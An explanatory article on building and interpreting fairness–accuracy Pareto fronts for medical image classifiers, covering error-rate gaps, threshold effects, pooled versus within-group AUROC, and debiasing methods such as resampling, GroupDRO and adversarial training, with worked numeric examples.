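# Fairness–accuracy Pareto fronts in medical image classification: how to build them, how to read them, and what they say about the cost of debiasing

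## What a fairness–accuracy Pareto plot shows

A fairness–accuracy Pareto plot is a scatter plot that compares machine-learning models built for the same task. Each point is one model. One axis shows the model's accuracy over all patients, and the other shows the difference in its error rate between two groups of patients, such as women and men or old and young. Medical imaging researchers use these plots because a model that reads chest X-rays, skin photographs or eye scans can do well on average and still miss much more disease in one group than in another. Many training methods are meant to shrink that difference but often lower accuracy, so the plot shows both. The name comes from the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who described efficiency as a state in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Engineers later applied this idea to choices between competing aims.

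### From a scan to a decision

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of a scan and outputs a score between 0 and 1 for some condition, such as an enlarged heart. Images that resemble the training images of patients with the condition get high scores. But decisions about individual patients often require a yes or a no, as Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*. So the developer picks a threshold. Patients who score at or above it count as positive, and the rest count as negative.

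Suppose a model scores five patients. The two with the disease score 0.9 and 0.4, and the three without it score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At a threshold of 0.5, the model misses one of the two sick patients, so its false negative rate (FNR), the share of patients with the disease that it misses, is 50%. It also flags one of the three healthy patients, so its false positive rate (FPR), the share of patients without the disease that it flags, is 33%. If the threshold drops to 0.2, the model catches both sick patients but flags two healthy ones. For any given set of scores, lowering the threshold never raises the FNR and never lowers the FPR.

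The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. The five patients above make six sick–healthy pairs, and the sick patient scores higher in five of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Because the AUROC depends only on the ranking, halving all five scores would leave it at 0.83, although a threshold of 0.5 would then miss both sick patients. "Overall" AUROC is calculated by pooling all groups before forming the pairs.

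A fairness gap is the absolute difference between two groups on a stated measure. Here, that measure is the share of sick patients the model misses, unless another is named. If a model misses 30 of 100 sick women and 18 of 100 sick men, the gap is 12 percentage points. The gap would be the same if the model missed 18 of the women and 30 of the men, because the difference is absolute.

Calibration is agreement between predicted risk and observed frequency. Suppose 100 women and 100 men all score 0.3, and 60 of the 200 turn out to be ill. The score is calibrated for the whole group, because 30% are ill. But if 45 of the ill patients are women and 15 are men, the score understates the women's risk, which is 45%, and overstates the men's, which is 15%. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) warn in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* that consistently underestimating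 a group's risk can leave it undertreated when the same threshold applies to everyone.

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It adjusts the network h so as to minimise the average error over the n training images,

(1/n) · Σ loss(h(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its correct label, and the loss a number that grows as the prediction departs from the label. Group membership appears nowhere in the formula. Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022), in *MEDFAIR*, a benchmark of fairness methods for medical images, use ERM as the baseline for exactly this kind of comparison. The formula does not force a gap on anybody, but it does not guard against one either. If 90% of the images come from one group, a change that lowers that group's average loss by 0.01 and raises the other group's by 0.05 still lowers the total (0.009 gained, 0.005 lost), and ERM will accept it.

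A debiasing method changes the data, the training or the decision rule to narrow the performance gap between groups. For instance, it might show the network more images from a small group or discourage internal features that reveal a patient's age, sex or race.

### Why a gap matters to patients

The clinical worry is underdiagnosis, which means telling a sick patient that nothing is wrong. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues are concerned with triage, when a hospital decides who sees a clinician first. A patient whom the software wrongly labels healthy moves down the queue and gets treatment late or not at all. They consider this potentially worse than a wrong diagnosis, because a misdiagnosed patient still reaches a clinician, who can use other evidence to catch the mistake.

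Which error rate captures underdiagnosis depends on the label. For a disease label such as an enlarged heart, it is the false negative rate. Chest X-ray datasets also have a "No Finding" label for images without any recorded disease. A positive prediction for that label means that no disease was detected, so the false positive rate captures underdiagnosis.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues measured that second rate in networks they trained on three large public collections of chest X-rays, separately and combined. In MIMIC-CXR, a collection from Boston, false "no finding" results were more common among women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance used as a rough proxy for low income. Those groups also had fewer errors in the opposite direction, so the networks were biased towards classifying them as healthy. If these patients'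 images were merely harder to classify, the networks would have made more errors of both kinds. In the collection from the US National Institutes of Health, by contrast, men had the higher rate, as did patients over 80, though the figure for the oldest patients was based on few test images. Errors were counted against labels that software had extracted from radiologists' reports, so some of the bias may be in the labels.

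Newer kinds of model have the same problem. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* examined a model that learns from images paired with text. On MIMIC-CXR, the model's rate of false "no finding" results differed by around 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

### Points, dominance and the front

Yang and colleagues plot the fairness gap against overall AUROC, so a model in the bottom right corner has high accuracy and a small gap. Other work uses the same design with different measures. *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity* (2026) plots balanced accuracy (the average of the share of sick patients and the share of healthy patients that the model gets right) and the difference in equalised odds. Equalised odds requires both the FNR and the FPR to be equal across groups. The paper includes a test on skin-lesion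 images, with women and men as the groups.

Now put three models on the plot:

- A has an AUROC of 0.85 and a gap of 20 points.
- B has an AUROC of 0.84 and a gap of 5 points.
- C has an AUROC of 0.83 and a gap of 10 points.

B is better than C on both axes, so there is no reason to choose C on these two measures. One model dominates another if its AUROC is at least as high, its gap is at least as small, and at least one of the two is strictly better. B therefore dominates C, and it would also dominate a model with the same AUROC as B and a gap of 7 points. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A ranks patients slightly better and B has a much smaller gap. Choosing between them means deciding how much missed illness a hundredth of AUROC is worth.

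The Pareto front of a collection of models is the set of models that no other model in the collection dominates. Here it consists of A and B. A line drawn through a front with many models usually rises to the right, because any model on the front with a higher AUROC than another also has a larger gap.

### The front somebody trained and the front that is possible

Whether a model is on the front depends on the other models in the collection. If someone trains a fourth model with an AUROC of 0.86 and a gap of 4 points, A and B both drop off the front, although neither has changed.

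This is the difference between an empirical front and an achievable one. The usual way to get an empirical front is the procedure in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* (2020): train a network for each of several settings of the balance between fairness and error, repeat this on several splits of the data, plot every network's results on test data, and throw away the dominated points. What remains is an estimate. The achievable front is an object from theory. Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, define it as a curve:

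τ*(ψ) = the smallest value of unfairness(h) over all models h in the class with accuracy(h) ≥ ψ.

For each minimum accuracy ψ, the curve gives the smallest unfairness among models that meet that minimum, counting every model that the chosen kind of network could represent and training could reach. Accuracy and unfairness are both measured over the full population, so, as Taufiq and colleagues note, nobody can compute the curve exactly from a finite dataset.

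An empirical front can differ from this curve for two reasons. First, a few hundred training runs may not include the best model. This can only make the front worse than the curve, because no trained model's true performance can exceed the best possible. Second, chance variation in the test sample can make a point look better or worse than it is. Taufiq and colleagues evaluated the same model on two different test samples from COMPAS, a criminal justice dataset, and got two different curves. Over accuracies from 0.62 to 0.66, one curve looked clearly worse than the other, and a reader who took them for two competing methods would have wrongly concluded that one method was better.

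Limited training data can also shift errors between groups. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, prove results for linear regression, a much simpler setting than image networks. A designer aims for a chosen point on the achievable front but has to estimate the model from a sample. The overall loss may rise only slightly while one group's error goes up and the other's goes down, so the errors are divided differently than the designer intended.

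Medical imaging papers differ in how carefully they word this. *A Multi-Objective Evaluation Framework for Analyzing Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs* (Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues, 2025) says that the true front is rarely reached in real problems and treats any set of trained models as an approximation. Yang and colleagues caption theirs "the best achievable fairness gap" under a minimum constraint on performance, which is correct only if "achievable" means achieved by the networks they trained. If no model on a plot combines a small gap with a high AUROC, the plot alone cannot show whether the images do not permit it or nobody has yet trained the right network.

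### A different front with the same name

Some papers use "Pareto front" for the trade-off in performance between groups. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) gives each group its own axis, with no axis for the gap between groups. A model is on this front if, as *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) puts it, any improvement for one group requires a loss for another. Martinez and colleagues call this condition "no unnecessary harm". Zong and colleagues plot such fronts for medical images, with one group's AUROC on each axis.

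The two fronts can contain different models. Suppose 80% of the sick patients belong to a larger group and 20% to a smaller one. To keep the arithmetic easy, this example uses the overall miss rate instead of AUROC.

| Model | Larger group missed | Smaller group missed | Overall missed | Gap | Front with gap as an axis | Front with one axis per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10% | 30% | 14% | 20 points | yes | yes |
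| Q | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0 points | yes | no |
| R | 30% | 10% | 26% | 20 points | no | yes |

Compared with P, Q misses three times as many patients in the larger group and no fewer in the smaller one. Philosophers call this levelling down, which means closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other. On a plot with one axis per group, P dominates Q, so Q is off the front. If the gap is an axis instead, Q is on the front because it has the smallest gap in the collection. R is on the front of the per-group plot because it is the best of the three for the smaller group. It is off the front of the plot with the gap because P has the same gap and a lower overall miss rate.

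Levelling down is hard to avoid if the aim is a gap of exactly zero. Martinez and colleagues simulate a problem with two groups in which no model on their front performs equally well for both. Moving along the front improves performance for one group and worsens it for the other. Closing the rest of the gap requires leaving the front and making performance worse for the better-served group without helping the other. They also prove that no model with equal error for all groups can have lower error for any group than the model on their front with the lowest worst-group error.

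Fallah and colleagues use a third definition, which falls between these two. One model dominates another only if neither group's error is higher, the gap is no larger, and at least one of these three quantities is strictly lower. Under this rule, P, Q and R all stay on the front. Readers therefore need to know a front's axes and dominance rule before interpreting it. From here on, "front" alone means a front with overall performance on one axis and the gap on the other.

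The AUROC given up for fairness is the difference between the highest AUROC on the plot and the AUROC at the point on the front where the gap becomes acceptable. Moving from A to B, for example, lowers AUROC by 0.01 and narrows the gap by 15 points. Which group loses is harder to see, because P and Q show that a smaller gap can mean pure loss for one group, so readers also need each group's error rates. Whether debiasing beat ordinary training (ERM) depends on where the ERM models lie. If every ERM model has a debiased model below it and to its right, by more than chance in the test sample could explain, debiasing helped. If some ERM models sit on the front within the acceptable range of gaps, a hospital could have had those results from ERM.

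## Choosing what each axis measures

Whether a model is on the Pareto front depends on which gap the fairness axis shows and which patients the AUROC compares. Papers differ on both, and these choices can affect whether debiasing appears to work.

### Measures for the fairness axis

Write Y for the true label (1 if the patient has the condition, 0 if not), S for the model's score and t for the threshold. The two error rates in group g are

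FNR_g = P(S < t | Y = 1, g) and FPR_g = P(S ≥ t | Y = 0, g),

where the bar means "among patients with". Many papers report sensitivity (1 − FNR) and specificity (1 − FPR) instead. A sensitivity gap is the same number as an FNR gap, and a specificity gap is the same number as an FPR gap. The other building block is AUROC_g, the AUROC computed inside group g alone.

| Measure | Formula | Needs a threshold | Better when |
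|---|---|---|---|
| FNR gap | max FNR_g − min FNR_g | yes | lower |
| FPR gap | max FPR_g − min FPR_g | yes | lower |
| Equalised odds difference | the larger of the FNR gap and the FPR gap | yes | lower |
| AUROC gap | max AUROC_g − min AUROC_g | no | lower |
| Worst-group AUROC | min AUROC_g | no | higher |

With two groups, the maximum minus the minimum is the absolute difference. With more groups, it compares the two extremes, and because it can never be negative, chance alone makes it positive. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) estimated that, among 117 chest X-ray models, the median model would have shown a gap of about 3 percentage points across four race groups even if the groups' true FPRs were equal. Yang and colleagues avoid part of the problem by comparing two large groups per attribute, such as patients over 80 and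 patients aged 18 to 40, but this leaves out the ages in between.

The equalised odds difference follows the worst-case definition in *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (2026). It is large when either error rate has a large gap, but it doesn't show which one. A model with an FNR gap of 12 points and an FPR gap of 5 gets the same value as a model with the two reversed.

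Worst-group AUROC can improve while the AUROC gap worsens, although both are calculated from the same group AUROCs. Suppose a new training method lifts one group's AUROC from 0.80 to 0.82 and the other's from 0.84 to 0.88. Both groups are better off, but the gap has grown from 0.04 to 0.06. Zong and colleagues saw this with some methods designed to perform stably on unfamiliar data. They suggest using the gap for zero-sum decisions, such as who gets one of a few intensive-care beds, and worst-group AUROC for diagnosis, where a correct result for one patient takes nothing from another. Levelling down can also narrow the gap. Dutt, Bohdal and colleagues (2023) note in *FairTune* that, in the extreme, a model could close it by performing terribly for everybody. They mostly optimise for the worst-off group and report the gap alongside it.

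Some papers combine both axes into one number. *FairMedFM* (2024) divides the overall AUROC by one plus the standard deviation of the AUROC across groups. A model with an overall AUROC of 0.86 and a standard deviation of 0.04 scores 0.827, so it ranks below a model with an overall AUROC of 0.83 and a standard deviation of zero, which scores 0.83. Ranking models this way fixes how much accuracy to trade for equality, whereas a Pareto plot leaves that decision to the reader.

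### Which error the axis should show

Yang and colleagues measure underdiagnosis by plotting the FPR gap for "no finding" and the FNR gap for named diseases. The FNR gap for "no finding" would instead measure overdiagnosis, where the model fails to label healthy patients "no finding". *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the same study, reports that larger underdiagnosis gaps usually came with larger overdiagnosis gaps, though some combinations of disease and patient attribute didn't follow this pattern.

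The direction of the gap between groups can depend on the metric, as can its size. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict "no finding" on MIMIC-CXR. With ordinary training (ERM), the models wrongly cleared a larger share of sick Black patients than of sick White patients, and wrongly flagged a smaller share of healthy ones, as Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had also reported. Yet neither AUROC nor calibration error differed significantly between the two groups. Zhang and colleagues point out that when one group has higher sensitivity and lower specificity, judging which group is worse off requires first deciding how harmful each kind of mistake is.

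### Sex gaps in pneumonia detection

A July 2026 study shows how much can depend on what each axis measures. In *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk (2026) trained a standard image network to detect pneumonia on a public collection of 26,684 chest X-rays, with and without debiasing. They trained each version from five random starting points and averaged the five predictions. For debiasing, every training batch contained equal numbers of men and women with and without pneumonia. A second branch of the network also predicted the patient's sex, and training suppressed the features that made this prediction possible. The test set held 250 X-rays with pneumonia and 250 without for each sex.

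| | Ordinary training | Debiased |
|---|---|---|
| Overall AUROC | 0.859 | 0.864 |
| AUROC, men | 0.882 | 0.878 |
| AUROC, women | 0.837 | 0.851 |
| AUROC gap | 0.045 | 0.026 |
| Pneumonia cases missed, men and women | 45 and 50 | 35 and 49 |
| FNR gap | 2.0 points | 5.6 points |
| False alarms, men and women | 55 and 73 | 63 and 69 |
| FPR gap | 7.3 points | 2.5 points |

(The published FPR gaps differ from the counts by a tenth of a point.)

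The debiased model dominates the ordinary one if the fairness axis shows the AUROC gap, the FPR gap or the equalised odds difference, since its AUROC is slightly higher and all three disparities are smaller. The equalised odds difference, for example, falls from 7.3 to 5.6 points. But if the axis shows the FNR gap, which is the relevant measure for a triage tool, the ordinary model has the better fairness value and neither model dominates.

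The FNR gap widened because men gained more than women. The debiased model missed ten fewer men and one fewer woman than the ordinary model. Someone who cares about the worst-off group would prefer the debiased model on this measure too.

The evidence that the FNR gap widened is weak. Its 95% interval runs from −4.9 to 9.0 points before debiasing and from −0.6 to 12.2 after it (positive values mean that the model missed more women), and nine patients account for the change. Haupt and colleagues also chose a separate threshold for each model, 0.462 for the ordinary one and 0.425 for the debiased one, so some of the change may come from the threshold rather than the network. The study shows that the verdict on debiasing can depend on the measure, but it is poor evidence that this kind of debiasing generally makes detection less equal.

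The two gaps would also affect different numbers of patients in practice, because half of the test patients had pneumonia by design. Suppose instead that 10% of 1,000 men and 10% of 1,000 women have it, and that the error rates stay the same. Ordinary training would then produce 2 more missed cases and about 66 more false alarms among the women than among the men. After debiasing, the differences would be about 6 and 22. Haupt and colleagues note that false alarms can lead to more scans, unnecessary antibiotics and avoidable hospital admissions. Debiasing would therefore widen the gap in missed cases by about 4 and narrow the gap in false alarms by about 44, and whether that is worth it depends on what the hospital uses the model for.

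### Thresholds move points on one axis only

An error-rate gap, unlike the AUROC, changes with the threshold, and papers set the threshold by different rules:

- Yang and colleagues maximise the F1 score, which is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts the sick patients the model catches, FP the false alarms and FN the missed cases. They do this separately for each dataset, task, training method and patient attribute.
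- Haupt and colleagues maximise the sum of sensitivity and specificity (a rule known as Youden's J).
- Lotfinia and colleagues pick the threshold that gives a sensitivity of 80% on validation images, which they keep apart from the test set.
- *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* aims for roughly equal sensitivity and specificity.
- Glocker and colleagues, according to the review *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, fix the overall FPR at 20%.

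The threshold that maximizes F1 depends on how common the disease is. When fewer of a hospital's patients are sick, false alarms weigh more heavily in F1, so the best threshold tends to rise and the model misses a larger share of the sick patients.

An invented model shows how far the rule can move a point. Its raw scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 for the healthy patients in each group, and another for the sick patients. (The network then converts the scores to values between 0 and 1, which leaves their order unchanged.) In group B, healthy patients average 0 and sick patients average 1.19. In group A, both averages are 0.62 higher. The model still separates sick from healthy patients equally well in both groups, with an AUROC of 0.80 in each.

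| Threshold | FNR, A and B | FNR gap | FPR, A and B | FPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% and 25% | 15 points | 55% and 31% | 24 points |
| 1.5 | 38% and 62% | 24 points | 19% and 7% | 12 points |
| 2.5 | 75% and 90% | 15 points | 3% and 1% | 2 points |

The AUROC is the same in all three rows. If one research group used a threshold of 0.5 and another used 1.5, their results would sit 9 percentage points apart on an FNR-gap axis, even though the network is identical. Models on the same plot therefore need the same threshold rule. Even then, a small gap may only reflect an extreme threshold, since flagging everybody or nobody would bring both gaps to zero.

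Real models often look like this example. Lotfinia and colleagues fitted simple classifiers on top of nine existing image networks for 13 chest X-ray findings, giving 117 models. In MIMIC-CXR, no model had a statistically significant race difference in AUROC, but 107 had one in FPR, with a median gap of 12 points. In Stanford's CheXpert dataset, the counts were 0 and 54, with a median FPR gap of 6 points. Groups with fewer false alarms also tended to have more missed findings. Among MIMIC-CXR patients under 40, the median FPR was 13% for Hispanic patients and 28% for White patients, and the models caught 50% and 70% of the findings, respectively. A shift in scores between groups produces this pattern, and separate thresholds for each group could in principle correct it without retraining.

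The nonsignificant results don't rule out moderate race differences in AUROC. In MIMIC-CXR, the median difference was 0.060, but a typical model needed about 0.082 to reach significance, even before correction for multiple testing. For age, by contrast, 64 of the 117 models tested within hospitals ranked patients significantly better in some groups than in others. A paper that plots the AUROC gap by race could still report no detectable unfairness in models whose false-alarm rates differ by 12 points.

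### Which pairs the overall AUROC counts

Using overall AUROC for the accuracy axis is also a problem because it pools the groups, so many of its pairs contain a sick patient from one group and a healthy patient from the other.

Let n⁺_g be the number of sick patients in group g, n⁻_h the number of healthy patients in group h, and N⁺ and N⁻ the totals. There are N⁺ · N⁻ pairs altogether, and the overall AUROC is the share that the model puts in the right order (leaving ties aside). For each combination of groups, the number of correctly ordered pairs is the number of pairs, n⁺_g · n⁻_h, times the chance that the sick patient from g scores higher than the healthy patient from h. Adding up the combinations and dividing by the total gives

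AUROC = Σ over g and h of (n⁺_g · n⁻_h) / (N⁺ · N⁻) · AUROC(g, h).

When g and h are the same group, AUROC(g, h) is the ordinary within-group AUROC. When they differ, it is the cross-group AUC (xAUC), which Kallus and Zhou (2019) introduced in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*. They prove the same decomposition using proportions instead of counts. *Towards Model-Agnostic Post-Hoc Adjustment for Balancing Ranking Fairness and Algorithm Utility* (2020) states it with pair counts, as here.

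Now give the invented model some patients: 400 sick and 600 healthy in group A, and 100 sick and 900 healthy in group B.

| Sick patient from | Healthy patient from | Pairs | Weight | AUROC with the score shift | AUROC without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 240,000 | 32% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B | B | 90,000 | 12% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| A | B | 360,000 | 48% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| B | A | 60,000 | 8% | 0.66 | 0.80 |
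| All | All | 750,000 | 100% | 0.837 | 0.80 |

More than half of the pairs match a sick patient from one group with a healthy patient from the other. The shift helps in the 360,000 of these pairs where the sick patient belongs to group A and hurts in the 60,000 where the sick patient belongs to group B. As a result, the overall AUROC is 0.837, higher than the AUROC in either group.

Suppose a debiasing method removes the shift by lowering every score in group A by 0.62. The two groups now have identical score distributions for sick patients and for healthy patients, so the FNR gap is zero at every threshold. The ranking of patients within each group hasn't changed, so the model separates sick from healthy patients in each group as well as before. But on a plot with the FNR gap measured at a threshold of 1.5, the overall AUROC falls from 0.837 to 0.80 as the gap falls from 24 points to zero,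 and a reader would conclude that fairness required giving up 0.037 of AUROC.

If the shift favoured group B instead, the two cross-group values would swap and the overall AUROC would be 0.741. Removing the shift would then raise it to 0.80, so debiasing would appear to improve accuracy. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) describes how inconsistent ranking between clusters can lower the overall AUROC even when the model ranks patients well within every cluster. Part of an apparent loss or gain in accuracy can therefore come from the choice of axis.

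Cross-group pairs matter when patients from both groups share one queue, because their ranking decides who waits. In Kallus and Zhou's example, heart-risk scores from the Framingham study, a long-running study of heart disease, had an AUROC of 0.768 among women and the same among men. But a man who became ill outranked a woman who stayed healthy 79.5% of the time, while a woman who became ill outranked a man who stayed healthy 73.7% of the time. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, warn for this reason that comparing AUROCs between groups can mislead. *Minimax AUC Fairness* (2022) adds that equal cross-group values don't guarantee equal values within the groups.

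### When a difference in prevalence is clinical information

In the example, 40% of group A is sick and 10% of group B. Suppose an X-ray shows a sign that is three times as common in sick patients as in healthy ones. For a patient in group A, the odds of illness rise from 40:60 to 120:60, which is a 67% risk. For a patient in group B, they rise from 10:90 to 30:90, which is a 25% risk. A calibrated score has to reflect this difference in risk, even though the image evidence is the same.

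The scores in the example would be calibrated in both groups only if the shift were about 1.5, well above 0.62. The overall AUROC would then be 0.85, the highest that any shift could give. The cross-group values would be about 0.97 and 0.41, and a shared threshold of 1.5 would miss 12% of the sick patients in group A and 62% of those in group B. A large difference between the two cross-group values can therefore occur even when the risk estimates are calibrated, so it does not prove that the model is badly built. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier theory showing that, when prevalence differs between groups, an imperfect risk score cannot both be calibrated within every group and satisfy equalised odds (in the version that compares average scores). The example shows this conflict, since removing the shift equalises the error rates but discards accurate information about risk.

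All of this assumes that the recorded difference in prevalence is real and will still hold where the hospital uses the model. Breast cancer is the clear case, and Yang and colleagues use it as an example. Sex directly causes the difference in risk, so a model should rely on it as much as the true effect warrants. Race is much less clear because, in the chest X-ray tasks they studied, it may affect disease only indirectly, for example through income and living conditions, and that link can vary by place and over time. They leave the decision about using race as a proxy to whoever deploys the model.

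The labels may also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues report that, in earlier checks against radiologists' own labels, the software that extracts "no finding" labels from radiologists' reports reached an F1 score of only 54% on MIMIC-CXR. If such errors are more common in one group, the recorded prevalence will differ between groups even when the true prevalence doesn't. Undertesting can have the same effect, because an untested sick patient may be recorded as healthy. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), which studies this source of label bias, reports within-group and cross-group AUCs separately.

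Pooling patients from different hospitals can also make a fairness measure misleading. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled the patients of all hospitals, AUROC differed significantly by race for 40 of their 117 models, but it did so for none of them within either of the two hospitals that record race. The race groups came from the two hospitals in different proportions, so the pooled comparison of groups was partly a comparison of hospitals. A shift in scores that reflects which hospital took the X-ray doesn't help predict a patient's risk at a third hospital.

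### What to report next to the plot

The simplest check on a plot with overall AUROC is to redraw it with worst-group AUROC, which contains no cross-group pairs, on the accuracy axis. If the drop in AUROC from debiasing shrinks or vanishes on the second plot, most of it came from ranking patients across groups. If the drop remains, the model has probably become worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones within at least one group. The preprint by Yang and colleagues includes this check. Their main result on MIMIC-CXR held on both versions: some debiased models narrow the gap at a similar AUROC. Worst-group AUROC can be noisy when the worst group is small. An average of the within-group AUROCs, weighted by their numbers of pairs, is less noisy but can hide poor performance on a small group, so it makes sense to report both.

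The cross-group values belong in an accompanying table, with the number of sick and healthy patients in each group, so that readers can recompute the weights and see how much of the overall AUROC comes from pairs across groups. When there are more than two groups, Pfohl and colleagues compare each group with everyone outside it. They compute the chance that a sick member of the group scores higher than a healthy outsider, and the chance that a sick outsider scores higher than a healthy member.

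For the fairness axis, the table should give each group's FNR and FPR, the threshold, and the rule used to choose it. Reporting only the gap between groups would have hidden that the debiased pneumonia model helped men and changed little for women. The table should also have a calibration column for each group, since neither AUROC nor error rates at a single threshold show whether a score of 0.3 corresponds to the same risk in every group.

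## Training the models that go on the plot

A Pareto plot needs many trained models, and most of them come from methods that change how a network learns. Each method targets a particular cause of a gap between groups, and Zong and colleagues list several such causes in medical images. One group may supply few of the images, or the disease may be more common in one group. The network may rely on a clue that merely accompanies the disease in the training data. The labels may be wrong more often for one group, or the disease may be harder to see, as with low-contrast lesions on darker skin. Changing the training cannot add contrast to a photograph or correct a wrong label, so the methods below mostly deal with group size, prevalence and misleading clues. They use a patient's group only during training, if at all, and the finished model needs only the image.

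### Resampling to equal group sizes

Resampling changes how often the network sees each image. The program picks a group at random, with equal probability for every group, then picks an image from that group. Zhang and colleagues call this Balanced ERM, because it minimises the average error in an imaginary population where all groups are the same size.

With 4,500 images from one group and 500 from the other, ordinary training (ERM) would accept a change that lowers the larger group's average loss by 0.01 and raises the smaller group's by 0.05, because the overall average loss falls by 0.004. If resampling makes each group supply half of the images, the same change raises the average by 0.02, so training rejects it. But resampling adds no new patients. The network sees each image from the smaller group nine times as often as each image from the larger one, and it may memorise those images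 without learning anything that helps with new patients.

The effect of balancing also depends on how the groups are defined. In the earlier example, group A had 400 sick and 600 healthy patients, and group B had 100 sick and 900 healthy. Both groups have 1,000 patients, so balancing by group changes nothing. Balancing by group and disease together means drawing equal numbers of sick and healthy patients from each group. Half of the images from each group then show disease, so knowing a patient's group no longer helps predict disease. However, training on this sample harms calibration, because the network will overstate the risk of disease, especially in group B, where the true rate is 10%.

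The number of cells grows quickly when one model predicts many findings. Yang and colleagues also trained models on 14 yes-or-no labels at once, which would split each demographic group into 2¹⁴ = 16,384 cells. They left resampling and GroupDRO out of that experiment for this reason.

### GroupDRO: more weight for the group with the highest loss

Equal numbers do not guarantee equal learning, because one group may be harder to fit. Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) responds to the losses themselves. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, replace the average loss with the loss of the worst-off group:

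minimise over h: max over g of (average loss of h in group g).

Their algorithm gives every group a weight q_g, equal at the start, and repeats three steps:

1. Compute each group's average loss on the current batch of images.
2. Multiply each q_g by exp(η · loss_g), where η is a step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Update the network to reduce the weighted loss, Σ q_g · loss_g.

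Suppose two groups have losses of 0.2 and 0.8, and η is 1 (far too large in practice, but easy to follow). After one step, the weights move from 0.50 each to 0.35 and 0.65. If the losses stay the same, the next step moves them to 0.23 and 0.77.

This scheme can fail when a large network memorises its training images, because the loss is then close to zero in every group and changing the group weights achieves little. Sagawa and colleagues saw this when training networks to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, with four groups defined by hair colour and sex. At the usual settings, ERM and GroupDRO both reached only 41.1% accuracy in the worst group. They then prevented memorisation by making the penalty on large network weights a thousand times stronger. Worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7% with GroupDRO but fell to 37.8% with ERM. Average accuracy was 93.5% with GroupDRO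 and 95.8% with ERM. A GroupDRO model without strong regularisation may therefore appear next to ERM on a Pareto plot only because nobody tried the right settings.

Models also tend to do worse on new images from small groups than their training loss on those groups suggests. Sagawa and colleagues offset this by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training images from the group and C is a tunable constant. In a bird-recognition task, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

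GroupDRO is less suitable when a group's loss is high for reasons that training cannot fix. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log of the probability the model gave to the correct label. If a model gives every patient their group's prevalence as the predicted probability of disease, its average cross-entropy is 0.67 in group A, where 40% are sick, and 0.33 in group B, where 10% are. GroupDRO would start by giving more weight to group A even if disease were equally easy to see in both groups. Wrong labels can have the same effect. A radiologist working with Zhang and colleagues checked 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that software had labelled "no finding", and the labels were least accurate for patients over 80. If GroupDRO used age groups on this dataset, it could give the most weight to the group with the least accurate labels.

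### Adversarial removal of group information

If enlarged hearts are more common among the older patients in a dataset, a network may treat signs of age as evidence of an enlarged heart. Adversarial training is meant to remove such clues. The best-known version, the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), comes from *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015). It was designed to adapt a classifier from one dataset to another, and fairness researchers use it with demographic groups in place of datasets.

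The network has three parts. A feature extractor turns the image into a list of numbers, called features. A disease classifier and a group classifier (the adversary) each make a prediction from those features. Written for demographic groups, the loss over n training images is

E = (1/n) · Σ L_disease(i) − λ · (1/n) · Σ L_group(i),

where L_disease(i) and L_group(i) are the two classifiers' losses on image i, and λ sets how much the group term counts. The extractor and the disease classifier change so as to make E smaller. The group classifier changes so as to make E larger, which means getting better at recognising the group. At each training step:

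1. The extractor computes the features, and both classifiers make their predictions.
2. Each classifier improves at its own task.
3. The extractor changes in the direction that lowers the disease loss and raises the group loss.

A gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the group classifier trains the extractor to remove information about group membership. The layer passes the features forward unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient on the way back. If training succeeds, the group classifier can predict the group no better than chance.

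When disease prevalence differs between groups, DANN's loss rewards the extractor for discarding information about the disease, because that information helps predict the group. In the example, 80% of the sick patients belong to group A and 60% of the healthy patients belong to group B. Someone who knew only whether each patient was sick could guess the group correctly 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

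Conditional DANN (CDANN) avoids this by applying the constraint separately to sick and healthy patients. The features must not reveal a patient's group within either set, but they may differ between the two sets. Zhang and colleagues' adversarial method imposes the same condition on the final score instead of the features. The pneumonia study by Haupt and colleagues solved the problem by balancing batches by sex and disease, so that disease was unrelated to sex within them.

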